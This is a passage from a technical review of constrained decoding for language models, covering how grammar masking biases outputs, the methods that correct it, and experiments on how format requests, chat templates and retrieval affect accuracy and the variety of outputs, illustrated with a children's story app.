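| Approximately aligned decoding | Closer than masking | Some rewriting after each error |
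| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Approaches it with more steps | A partial or full rewrite per step |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Approaches it with more parallel texts | Several texts per output |
| Correction from parser state | Learned approximation | Fitting once per grammar and model |
| Drafting before constraining | Changes the target | A free draft per output |
| GrammarRL | Changes the model | Training for each grammar |

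Rejection sampling is the simplest method. The model generates outputs without constraints until one is valid. In the invented test of the app's grammar, 60 of 100 unconstrained stories fit the screen, so rejection sampling would need about 1.7 attempts per valid story, and there would be little reason to use a more complex method.

The number of attempts needed rises steeply for long texts and strict rules. If each token has a 1 percent chance of breaking a rule, a 500-token text takes about 152 attempts on average. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for files to test the database software SQLite, and only 2 of 500 fit their grammar.

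Methods from 2023 and 2024 were designed to waste less of this work. ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures, 2024) records each failed text, removes its probability and starts again. It works well when a few errors cause most of the failures, but it is slow when there are many different errors. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than samples from plain masking.

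Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, point out that masking and ASAp differ only in how far they go back after an error. Masking deletes the last token, while ASAp deletes the whole text. Their method randomly chooses how far to go back, and usually stops at a recent point where several next tokens were likely.

They tested it on lipograms, texts that avoid a particular letter. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model did five tasks, such as writing a story or explaining how to tie a tie, once with each vowel banned. Four AI researchers rated 25 outputs each without knowing which method had produced them.

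| Method | Quality (1–5) | Follows the rule's intent (1–3) | Model calls per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

Free generation used the banned letter every time. Masking never did, but it often produced misspelled words because the model began an ordinary word and the mask then blocked a letter it needed. For example, its instructions for tying a tie, written without the letter I, describe a "necktube" and give lengths in "unches". ASAp often reached the limit of 2,000 model calls after a few words, which explains its low score for quality. With 25 outputs per method and one rater for each, small differences in the table mean little, but the gap in quality between masking and approximately aligned decoding is almost a full point.

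The advantage was smaller for code. Melcer and colleagues had a 15-billion-parameter model write Python programs while software blocked calls to functions that did not exist. On the tasks where the methods gave different results, 22.1 percent of programs written with masking passed their tests, compared with 25.9 percent for approximately aligned decoding and 26.1 percent for ASAp.

AdapTrack, Li and colleagues' method for the PyTorch problem, also backtracks. Once it finds that "rank" is invalid, it recalculates the probability of the earlier choice, "matrix", which falls from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. It then keeps "matrix" only 0.9 percent of the time. On completions drawn from real code, AdapTrack improved on masking's results by up to 39 percent in relative terms. On HumanEval, a general programming benchmark, the largest gain was 8 percent.

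### Sampling among valid texts

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with a masked output and repeatedly tries to replace it. At each step, the software cuts the text at a random point, uses masking to write a new ending, and decides whether to keep the new version. In the simplest variant, which rewrites the whole text each time, it accepts the new text with probability

min(1, [P(new) / q(new)] / [P(old) / q(old)])

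where P is the model's own probability and q is the probability under masking. This penalises texts that masking has made too likely.

In the five-bit example, P/q is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every other valid string. The software therefore always accepts a move away from 00000, but accepts a move to it one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.5 to 0.27 after one step, 0.16 after two and 0.059 after ten, which is almost exactly 1/17.

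Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that on benchmark problems, ten steps of this variant reduced the divergence from the target to about a fifth of what it was with masking. Each step requires generating another text, so the delay might be a problem for an app that writes on demand, but it would not be for one that prepares stories overnight.

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several texts in parallel. Along the way, it reweights them to correct the bias from masking, drops those with low weights and copies those with high weights. Using more texts brings the distribution of outputs closer to the target distribution, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of texts.

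### Learning the correction in advance

An app that uses the same grammar for every request can do much of this work once. Özgü and colleagues sample 1,000 free outputs from the model and record the automaton's state and the next token at every step. They label each step by whether the finished output was valid, and train a small model, SHIM, to predict that label. The prediction is an estimate of c. During generation, the software multiplies each valid token's probability by this estimate and rescales.

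On 14 grammars for logic formulas, SHIM's average divergence from the target was less than a quarter of masking's. SHIM took between 2.5 and 3.6 seconds per output, depending on the version, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp was limited to 100 samples per grammar, so these results don't show how close to the target it could get without that limit. A simple version of SHIM did better than masking on three of four database queries and worse on the fourth, the only one that combined two tables.

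SHIM has two weaknesses for a story app. It uses only the automaton's state and the next token, so it applies the same correction to a fox story and a dragon story that have reached the same point in the grammar. It also needs valid examples to learn from, and at the SQLite task's rate of 2 in 500, a sample of 1,000 would contain about four.

Training the main model is another option, but Kim and colleagues prove that it has a limit. For some models and constraints, no model that writes one token after another can match the target exactly, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt). Their method, GUARD, trains a model to approximate the target and then discards its invalid outputs. One equation links the quality of the result to its cost:

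KL(target ‖ trained model) = KL(target ‖ final outputs) + log₂(1 / acceptance rate)

Neither term on the right can be negative. If training brings the left side down to 1 bit, the software will accept at least half of the outputs, and the final outputs will be at most 1 bit from the target.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model for good answers instead of closeness to the target. For each input, the model produces four valid outputs under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output by how probable it is given the input and how well the copy can reconstruct the input from it. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely.

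Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on translation into written sign-language labels, classification of scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. GrammarRL raised test results by an average of 9.8 points over masking that always takes the most likely valid token. Training needed both scores. When it used only the reconstruction score, the largest model's result on finding names fell from 0.75 to 0.60, well below its level before training. Each new grammar requires new training. The tests also took only one output per input, so they don't show whether the trained models kept their variety.

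### Drafting before constraining

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* changes the prompt rather than the model or the mask. The model first writes a draft without the mask. The software adds this draft to the prompt, and the model then writes the final version under the mask. Because the prompt now contains the answer, the model gives more probability to the tokens that the format requires, so feasible mass rises.

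On school mathematics problems with answers in JSON, drafting raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15 to 39 percent and of a 14-billion-parameter model from 86 to 95 percent. The JSON in the paper's worked example has a single field, for the final answer, so the gain may come mainly from the draft giving the model room to work through the problem, rather than from higher feasible mass.

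The same problem affects the paper's test of what causes the loss. On harder problems, the largest model's accuracy was 76.0 percent with a plain prompt, 70.8 percent when the prompt described the format, and 47.6 percent when the software also enforced it. This suggests that masking is the main cause, but in other experiments, described in the next section, the format request did more harm than the decoder. Enforcing the format may have lowered accuracy mainly by preventing the model from reasoning first.

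Drafting is attractive for stories because the model can settle the plot before the grammar has any effect. Variety among the drafts would probably carry over to the final versions, but the paper measured accuracy and quality, not variety.

### Required words

Some constraints require words instead of forbidding them, as when a child asks for a story that includes "hedgehog", "moon" and "umbrella". Masking handles these lexical constraints badly. The model can always add a missing word later, so the mask blocks only the end token and doesn't steer the model towards the word until it tries to end the story.

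The usual remedy is a form of beam search, which keeps a list of the most probable partial texts and extends them all. The software has to track which required words have appeared. Three words have 8 possible combinations and ten have 1,024, so keeping a separate list for each combination soon takes a lot of computation. Grid beam search, from 2017, instead keeps one list for each number of words still missing.

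This saving biases the search toward using common words first. The search compares a partial story that has used "moon" with one that has used "umbrella", and it tends to keep the one with the more common word. Papay and Klinger (2026) confirmed this bias in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*. The correlation between a word's frequency and its position was −0.10 for random sets of five words and −0.28 for sets of related words.

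Their correction subtracts an estimate of how hard the missing words will be to include, which applies the idea behind c to a search. For the related words, it reduced the correlation to −0.06 and found texts to which the model assigned higher probability. But beam search looks for the single most probable text, so an app that used it would give every child who chose the same three words much the same story.

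### Is the model's distribution worth preserving?

Most of these corrections assume that the model's own distribution is good. Measuring KL divergence from the target cannot test that assumption, because every departure from the target counts as an error. Testing the assumption requires checking whether outputs closer to the target are also more useful.

Software testing offers one such test. A fuzzer looks for bugs by running a program on thousands of altered inputs, and it reaches more of the program's code if its starting inputs are valid and different from one another. For each method, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues gave a fuzzer 100 starting files from that method and ran it on SQLite five times, for an hour each. The fuzzer reached 28.3 percent of the branches in the code with files from masking, 29.9 percent with files from ASAp, and 33.7 percent with files from the best version of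 MCMC.

Correcting the distribution therefore helped, but among the three versions of MCMC, the ones further from the target reached slightly more of the code. The differences were small, and the study used one model and two programs, but the results suggest that once the worst of masking's bias is gone, closeness to the target is no longer a good guide to how much code will be reached.

Tuccio and colleagues found a clearer conflict in their translation task. Always taking the most likely valid token scored 0.34 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. Importance sampling, which draws ten masked texts and reweights them to undo masking's bias, scored 0.30, and sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.24. On classifying abstracts, importance sampling outscored the simple method, 0.44 to about 0.38. Both sampling methods also used extra scores for how well the output matched the input, so the comparison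 did not test the target alone. Still, the translation results show that methods designed to undo the bias can produce worse answers with ten times the computation.

The target also preserves the model's tendencies, including any lack of variety. In *NoveltyBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave fewer than two meaningfully different answers in ten attempts. If a model like that wrote the app's stories, a perfect correction would still produce the same one or two plots, all within the three-page limit. A developer who changes the temperature has already decided that the model's own distribution isn't quite what the app needs.

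Before choosing a correction, developers can check whether masking is reducing variety. They can generate stories without masking, keep the valid ones, and compare them with the same number of masked stories. The kept stories are exact samples from the target distribution. If they are more varied than the masked stories and at least as good, masking is reducing variety and a correction could restore it. If both sets repeat the same plots, the cause is the model, the prompt or the grammar's exclusions, and correcting the sampling will not help.

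## Experiments on formats and grammars

A developer who wants JSON from a model can ask for it in the prompt, enforce it in the decoder, or do both. Theory explains how enforcement can distort a model's probabilities, but not how much of the harm to a working product's outputs comes from enforcement and how much from the request. Experiments can separate the two by comparing free-form answers with answers to a prompt that requests a format, then adding enforcement without changing that prompt. Different experiments measure accuracy, writing quality or variety, and a format that doesn't harm one may still harm another.

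### One-word answers in JSON

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) measured how varied the answers of 44 models were. Each model answered 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree", four times. One version of the prompt asked for one word only, and another asked for JSON with a single field for the word. Nothing enforced the JSON format. The prompts had many valid answers, so the experiment tested which of them the models chose.

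The measure is answer-choice surprisal, which shows how unexpected a model's answer is, given the answers of the other 43 models. It is measured in bits:

surprisal = −log₂[(n + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers to the prompt, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 to n keeps the result finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose the other models gave 172 answers to "Name a tree" and named 8 different trees, with "oak" given 162 times. Another "oak" would score 0.14 bits, while a tree that no other model named would score 7.5 bits.

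The JSON request lowered average surprisal from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so a typical answer became about 16 percent more likely among the other models' answers. The effect was larger for the prompt "Pick a word", where the share of "serendipity" answers rose from 41 to 64 percent and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Surprisal for DeepSeek-v3.2, one of the least conventional models in plain chat, fell from 2.63 to 1.32 bits. Only six models changed by more than chance could explain, and all six moved towards the common answers.

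The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mainly made answers that were already the most common more frequent. For some models, it also changed which answer was most common. In 20 attempts at naming a color, Claude Fable 5 never said "cerulean" in plain chat but always said it in JSON.

Parikh repeated the test with three other data notations (XML, YAML and CSV) and with plain square brackets around the answer:

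| Requested format | Change in surprisal (bits) | "Serendipity" as a share of picked words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

The changes in surprisal were calculated only for models that used the format correctly at least 90 percent of the time. The changes for YAML and CSV were too small to distinguish from zero. Parikh suspects that training in tool use is the main cause, because models learn to write JSON and XML when they call other software but mostly just read YAML and CSV. That can't be the whole explanation, since YAML produced the highest share of "serendipity". Parikh tried only one wording for each request, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

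Enforcement added almost nothing to the effect of the request. Among the 36 models whose providers supported enforcement, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in plain chat, 1.56 with the request alone and 1.53 with both.

Surprisal compares models with one another, so a fall in it doesn't mean any single model became more repetitive. The number of different answers per attempt within a model barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.39. An app that uses one model would lose little variety between its own stories by this measure, but they might become more like those of other apps.

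Models' answers would probably be similar even without a format constraint. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) extended the plain-chat test to 105 models and 96 prompts. In 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers, compared with 36 percent of first answers from American undergraduates, who were listing as many examples as they could. The one-word limit did not cause the agreement, since "oak" was just as dominant when models could reply at any length.

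### Accuracy with and without enforcement

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The models answered freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Each format had a place for both reasoning and the answer. To isolate the decoder's effect, the researchers kept the prompt the same and switched format enforcement on or off.

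For the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect appeared with the request alone. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent but did not make the answers more accurate.

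Some effects were larger than the averages. For mathematics in JSON, requesting the format lowered the six models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. The smallest model, SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, lost 11.9 points with the request alone and 22.8 when the software also enforced the format.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) offers an explanation for such losses. A small model may need to write out partial results, and a rigid format makes it fit them into field names, quoted strings and data types designed for software. The model can then give a wrong answer in a valid format. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), strict enforcement made every output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points.

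By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that, with the same prompt and expected format, enforcing the format consistently matched or improved accuracy. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names. It reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer. Limiting the extracted answer to exactly four letters raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points across six models.

Two differences in method help explain the disagreement. The four-letter rule gave the software information about the right answer, which a rule about brackets and field names does not. Nguyen and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if software could not extract it, whereas Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers in broken formats. The stricter scoring is more relevant to a product that has to read the output, but it combines any harm that enforcement does to the reasoning with the benefit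 of making otherwise unreadable answers readable.

Requesting a format barely lowered the scores of several newer closed models. GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5. Most of the gains came from the logic puzzles, where the format seems to have made the models work through the clues more carefully.

The decoder clearly caused one failure. When it enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating the answer. Enforcing JSON had no such effect, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output had concentrated on JSON.

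### Room to reason

A request for JSON often makes a prompt longer and more demanding, so a loss in accuracy might come from the extra instructions. Fan tested this with a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as a detailed JSON prompt but left the format free. The models answered 100 hard mathematics problems, with these average accuracies over three runs:

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
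|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

For the two weaker models, most of the loss came from the format. Fan's explanation is that a model near the limit of its ability has little capacity left to track brackets and fields while it solves a problem.

Haiku lost accuracy because nearly half of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so it is better evidence for Fan's explanation. In separate runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 36.3 percent with the detailed JSON, 58.3 percent with JSON that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and 59.0 percent with no format. The number of required fields therefore mattered much more than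 JSON itself.

Spare capacity is hard to measure independently. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate without a format, so their accuracy would not have predicted which one a format would hurt. Fan points instead to efficiency, since on problems that both models solved, Sonnet typically needed 94 tokens and Haiku 665. But Sonnet's resilience is uncertain, because it scored only 60 and 63 percent when Fan later repeated the detailed JSON test. Fan attributes those scores to a change in the provider's service.

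Fan also questions whether the strongest models are unaffected by format constraints. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent with JSON. The drop could be due to chance, but it raises the possibility that strong models appear unaffected because most tests are too easy for them.

A format lowers scores most when it leaves no room for reasoning. GPT-4o scored 56.3 percent without a format and 17.0 percent when it had to return JSON containing only the answer. Adding a field for reasoning raised its score to 58.7 percent. GPT-4o-mini fell to 10 percent when it had to submit its answer as a call to another program, because it wrote only the call and no reasoning.

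### When the decoder is to blame

The experiments suggest that the decoder is not the main problem, at least for simple formats that the prompt describes. This is consistent with the theory, because a clear request makes invalid tokens less likely even before the decoder masks them. Lee and colleagues left out tests that enforced a format without mentioning it in the prompt, because the outputs were incoherent.

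Fan's results also suggest that the content of a format can matter more than whether it is enforced. GPT-4o-mini scored 51 percent in a mode that guaranteed valid JSON but specified no fields, and 34 percent when the prompt requested the detailed JSON but nothing enforced it.

GPT-4o did worse with answer-only JSON, which also supports the earlier suspicion that the large loss from enforcement in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* came mainly from a lack of room to reason. A format with a reasoning field might have avoided most of that loss.

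The case against the decoder is stronger when a grammar restricts content. The formats that Parikh and Lee and colleagues enforced left the model free to write almost anything inside the fields. The worst distortions in the previous section came from grammars that blocked text the model was likely to write, such as the name of a function that no longer existed. The story app's grammar restricts both format and content. Its three-page layout resembles the formats in these experiments, and clearly asking the model for that layout would probably remove most of the distortion it causes. But the approved word list could still block likely words throughout the story, and none of these experiments compared variety with and without such a list.

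### Write first, format second

If formatting interferes with thinking, a developer can separate the two, as the draft-based method in the previous section does. Lee and colleagues first prompted each model without mentioning a format, then asked it in a second call to convert its answer to the required format. Compared with a single call, this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it significantly in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points.

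Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted answer also helped, improving 43 combinations but worsening 11. The two-call method was therefore safer, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens. To use fewer tokens, Fan tried a single prompt that told the model to think first and then format its solution. This recovered about 80 percent of Haiku's loss and 87 percent of GPT-4o-mini's.

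Lee and colleagues also tested writing quality, which matters more for stories. Five models completed 500 open-ended writing tasks, and GPT-5.2 scored the results. Asking for LaTeX, without enforcing it, lowered the scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100. To check whether GPT-5.2 had penalized the markup rather than the writing, the researchers removed the markup and had the text scored again, but the losses remained. Writing first and formatting second reduced the losses to between 0.5 and 7.0 points. Hidden reasoning did not help, with losses of 6.5 to 18.6 points.

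A model judge gave these writing scores, and they cover only one format, which is much more elaborate than the story app's three labelled pages, so the app's writing might suffer less. The scores are still a good reason for the app's makers to have the story written before the layout is added.

Neither study tested how writing first affects variety, and reasoning before answering might reduce it. Parikh's larger census included 25 models whose reasoning users could switch off. Their average surprisal was 2.10 bits with reasoning off and 1.54 bits with the default settings, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers with the default settings. Choosing one word is very different from drafting a story, so the app's makers would need to compare the plots from each method.

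### Chat templates and a rule about colons

Software usually wraps a user's message in a hidden template before a chat model receives it. The template contains special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether this template reduces variety. They gave five models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, the same instructions with and without the template.

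Outputs were more varied without the chat template in 41 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 for story completion. When Llama 3 continued short everyday stories, the average embedding distance between its versions was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without. The exact markers in the template mattered little. Replacing them with meaningless ones increased variety only slightly, and even plain labels for "user" and "assistant" left the outputs less varied than a bare instruction did.

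Raising the temperature did not close the gap, and asking for creativity usually didn't either. On one set of story prompts, the distance was 0.33 with the template, 0.34 with the template and a request for creativity, and 0.48 with the bare instruction. Parikh saw a related problem with one-word answers. Asking 44 models for an unusual fruit instead of any fruit raised the number of different answers from 4 to 12, but 78 percent of the answers were "durian" or "rambutan".

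Some of the extra variety without a template may be bad answers. These models learned to follow instructions inside a template, so without one they may drift off the task, which registers as diversity when measured by embedding distance. When Yun and colleagues removed the template from a three-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39 to 24 percent. An automatic scorer also rated the answers written with the template higher.

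A further experiment suggests the trade-off is avoidable. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same instructions without any template. Its outputs were more varied on all six tasks where variety was measured by embedding distance, and it scored 44 percent on school mathematics, although it did slightly worse on code. Companies that train their own models can do this, but developers whose apps use a commercial chat service usually can't change the template.

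Even a small rule about punctuation can affect variety. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, collecting 100 responses from each model to each of ten versions of the prompt. When the prompt banned titles and colons, the models produced fewer ideas, and the share of ideas that appeared only once in the whole collection was 5.9 percentage points lower than with the basic prompt. The average originality of the ideas did not fall.

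The researchers conclude that restricting the form also restricted the ideas, but their measure of uniqueness was based on exact wording. If two models suggested the same greenhouse under different titles, removing the titles would turn two unique entries into duplicates without changing either idea. All ten prompts asked for JSON, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a rule, not the effect of JSON itself.

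The repeated responses are useful for planning other tests because they show how much results vary by chance. Differences between prompts explained 36 percent of the variation in originality and 4 percent of the variation in the number of ideas. Differences between responses from the same model to the same prompt explained 11 percent of the variation in originality and 34 percent in the number of ideas. A developer who compares one story in JSON with one in plain text could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the format.

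### Steering towards unused parts of a grammar

A grammar can allow far more variety than a model uses. In *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model write 1,000 email addresses under a grammar that covers all valid ones. The outputs covered only 18.6 percent of the states in the grammar's automaton. Some valid forms never appeared, such as addresses with quotation marks around the name. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased coverage only to 23.3 percent.

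Their remedy keeps a record of where the model has already been:

1. After each output, the software counts every move that the output made from one state of the automaton to another.
2. While the model writes the next output, the software finds the least-used move that each valid token would make. The rarer that move, the larger the token's reward.
3. The software divides the reward by a penalty, which grows if the token leads to a state that the current output has already visited many times.
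4. It adds the result to the token's logit and draws a token as usual.

The adjusted score is

new logit = old logit + 0.5 × (highest valid logit − lowest valid logit) × reward / penalty

Using the difference between the highest and lowest logits keeps the adjustment in proportion to the model's own token scores. The penalty, which prevents loops, is 3 × (1 + m), where m is the number of earlier visits to the most-visited state on the token's path. Without the penalty, the model kept getting stuck while writing color codes, repeating a digit until it reached the length limit.

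Luan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary masking, using 1,000 email addresses and 1,000 color codes for web pages from each:

| Share of the automaton used | Email, masking | Email, steered | Color, masking | Color, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 18.60% | 95.35% | 16.96% | 62.49% |
| Transitions | 20.45% | 31.56% | 7.59% | 24.94% |
| Paths | 13.68% | 77.78% | 9.12% | 42.05% |

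A transition is a move on a particular character, while a path here is a move between two states on any character. Generation averaged about 89 percent of its normal speed across four grammars.

The extra coverage was useful for testing software. The steered email addresses exercised 59 percent of the branches in a program that checks addresses, compared with 46 percent for the masked ones. However, coverage measures form, and the content did not always become much more varied. The Vendi score rose from 98 to 170 for the color codes, but only from 702 to 708 for the email addresses.

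The results for free text were worse. With a grammar that allowed any text without the word "bomb", steering raised the perplexity of the outputs from 54.6 to 138.0, as measured by a larger model. Perplexity shows how hard text is to predict. At 54.6, each token is about as uncertain as a draw from 55 equally likely ones. Higher perplexity can come from fresh ideas or nonsense, but the Vendi score rose by only 3 percent, from 477 to 492, so the text became much less natural with little gain in variety.

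An automaton that bans one word mainly tracks how much of that word the text has just spelled. Rewarding its rare states may encourage odd spellings, but those states are unrelated to the plot. The method would suit the story app better if the grammar included a list of settings or heroes, since each choice would then have its own path and the software could favor the ones the model had rarely chosen.

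## Experiments on curated knowledge and content requirements

A grammar controls the form of a story but not its facts. To control the facts, the app's makers can add approved documents from a curated source to each prompt, or train a model only on those documents.

### Retrieval from an approved collection

The usual way to show a model documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG:

1. In advance, the software splits the approved documents into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector.
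2. When a request arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and finds the passages with the most similar vectors.
3. It adds the best few passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual.

In the last step, the model can still use information from outside the collection. A passage on what hedgehogs eat makes the model more likely to write "beetles", but it may still repeat the popular belief, learned in pretraining, that hedgehogs should drink milk. The software could allow only word-for-word quotations from the passages, but then the app could not write new stories.

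The effect on variety is harder to predict, because passages might crowd out the model's own ideas or supply ones it would rarely produce. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, which compares retrieval with two other ways to reduce hallucination (a model's tendency to state false things as fact). The benchmarks were NeoCoder for programs and CS4 for stories.

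### NeoCoder and CS4

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced NeoCoder in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*. It contains 199 of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and makes them harder by banning familiar techniques. GPT-4 solves a problem and lists the techniques in its solution, such as loops or recursion. The software bans one of them at random, GPT-4 finds another solution, and the cycle repeats up to five times. A tested model then has to solve the problem without the banned techniques. NeoCoder gives it two scores:

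convergent score = (solutions that pass every test and use no banned technique) / (all solutions)

divergent score = average over all solutions of |T \ H| / |T|

The divergent score is the fraction of techniques in a solution (T) that appear in none of 30 correct human solutions to the same problem (H), or |T \ H| / |T|. A program that uses four techniques, one of which no human used, scores 0.25. The score measures novelty relative to the human solutions. It doesn't require the program to work, and Lu and colleagues note that wrong answers can score well on it.

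Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) designed *CS4* around a suspicion about stories. A model that gets a request for a dragon story may simply retell a good one from its training data, but it will find fewer stories to copy if the request also makes 39 detailed demands. GPT-4 first writes a base story of under 500 words from a short idea. The tested model then revises that story to meet 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 requirements, and another model judges the result. The main scores are:

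QUC(n) = coherence × share of the n requirements satisfied

diversity = distinct-2 × distinct-3 × distinct-4

QUC stands for "quality under constraints". Coherence runs from 0 to 1, and a story with a coherence of 0.8 that meets half its requirements has a QUC of 0.4. The diversity score is built from distinct-n, so it reflects variety of wording rather than of plot.

### Verification, layer contrasting and retrieval

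Chain of verification has the model write a draft, write questions to check it, answer them, and then write a final version.

A model normally calculates token probabilities from its last layer. Layer contrasting, also known as DoLa, also calculates a set from an earlier layer and subtracts the earlier logits from the final ones, which favors tokens that became more likely between the two layers. Suppose the last layer gives "beetles" a probability of 0.5 and "milk" 0.4, while the earlier layer gave them 0.1 and 0.4. The ratios of final to earlier probabilities are 5 and 1, so if these were the only candidates, "beetles" would end up with a probability of about 0.83.

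Banerjee and colleagues tested five models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters on NeoCoder, and three of the smaller ones on CS4. The table shows approximate changes in the divergent score for NeoCoder and the diversity score for CS4, relative to the same models without each method:

| Method | NeoCoder | CS4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| Layer contrasting | −2.5% to +3%, mostly below zero | −8% to −2% |
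| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

Convergent scores barely changed with any method. Making a model more factual had no consistent effect on its creativity, and most of the changes were small. The largest gain came from the smallest model, Llama 1B.

The study did not isolate why chain of verification helped. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to explore alternatives, but giving it a second attempt might do the same. They suspect that layer contrasting suppresses early layers that contribute to unusual ideas, an explanation discussed in the next section. A simpler possible explanation is that the standard version of the method blocks every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, which could reduce variety on its own.

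The retrieval result is weak evidence about how a well-chosen source would perform. Codeforces problems are framed as short stories, while the collection consisted mostly of technical material such as coding tutorials and software documentation. A search for text similar to a problem about sharing sweets may not find the algorithm that solves it. The researchers did not measure whether the three passages added to each prompt were relevant, so the test may only show that irrelevant passages have little effect. They left retrieval out of the story test because CS4 has no natural collection to search.

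### The same documents or different ones

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that used a collection matched to the task. Ten models proposed 45,000 research ideas on 15 topics in machine learning. For each topic, the models received either no papers or the titles and abstracts of eight papers at a time. Five retrieval strategies each chose ten different sets of papers per topic from the collection of 24,836, and each model wrote five ideas from each set.

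This design separates two effects that a simple comparison would mix. For the four models from 2025, ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6 to 17.9 percent less diverse, by mean embedding distance, than ideas written without papers. But when the researchers pooled the ideas from all ten sets, four of the five strategies produced 10.2 to 18.1 percent more diversity than using no papers.

The fifth strategy followed chains of citations and barely changed pooled diversity (−0.8 percent). Its ten sets of papers were also the most alike. Across topics and strategies, sets of papers that differed more in meaning tended to produce more diverse ideas (correlation 0.50).

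For the story app, this suggests that always adding the same encyclopedia entry on hedgehogs would make hedgehog stories more alike. Rotating between entries on hibernation, night vision and garden ponds could make them more varied.

Wang and colleagues also measured which papers each idea depended on. They removed one paper from the prompt, kept the finished text fixed, and calculated how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Each idea had four parts: a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a plan for testing it. In 79.3 percent of ideas, no more than two of the eight papers ranked as most influential for any of the four parts. The first paper in the prompt accounted for 21.7 to 34.5 percent of the measured influence even after the researchers shuffled the order, compared with 12.5 percent if all eight had counted equally. A developer who supplies eight passages may therefore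 get output shaped mainly by one or two of them, and changing which passage comes first might be an easy way to add variety.

In newer models, retrieval no longer increased diversity, but it became more useful for quality. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of four model families, its average effect on embedding distance went from +0.015 to −0.015, mainly because the newer models' ideas were more varied without any papers. The quality of ideas generated without papers fell by 0.34 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.09 points for ideas generated with papers. The evidence on quality is weaker because the scores came from a model judge whose ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of three doctoral students on 20 ideas.

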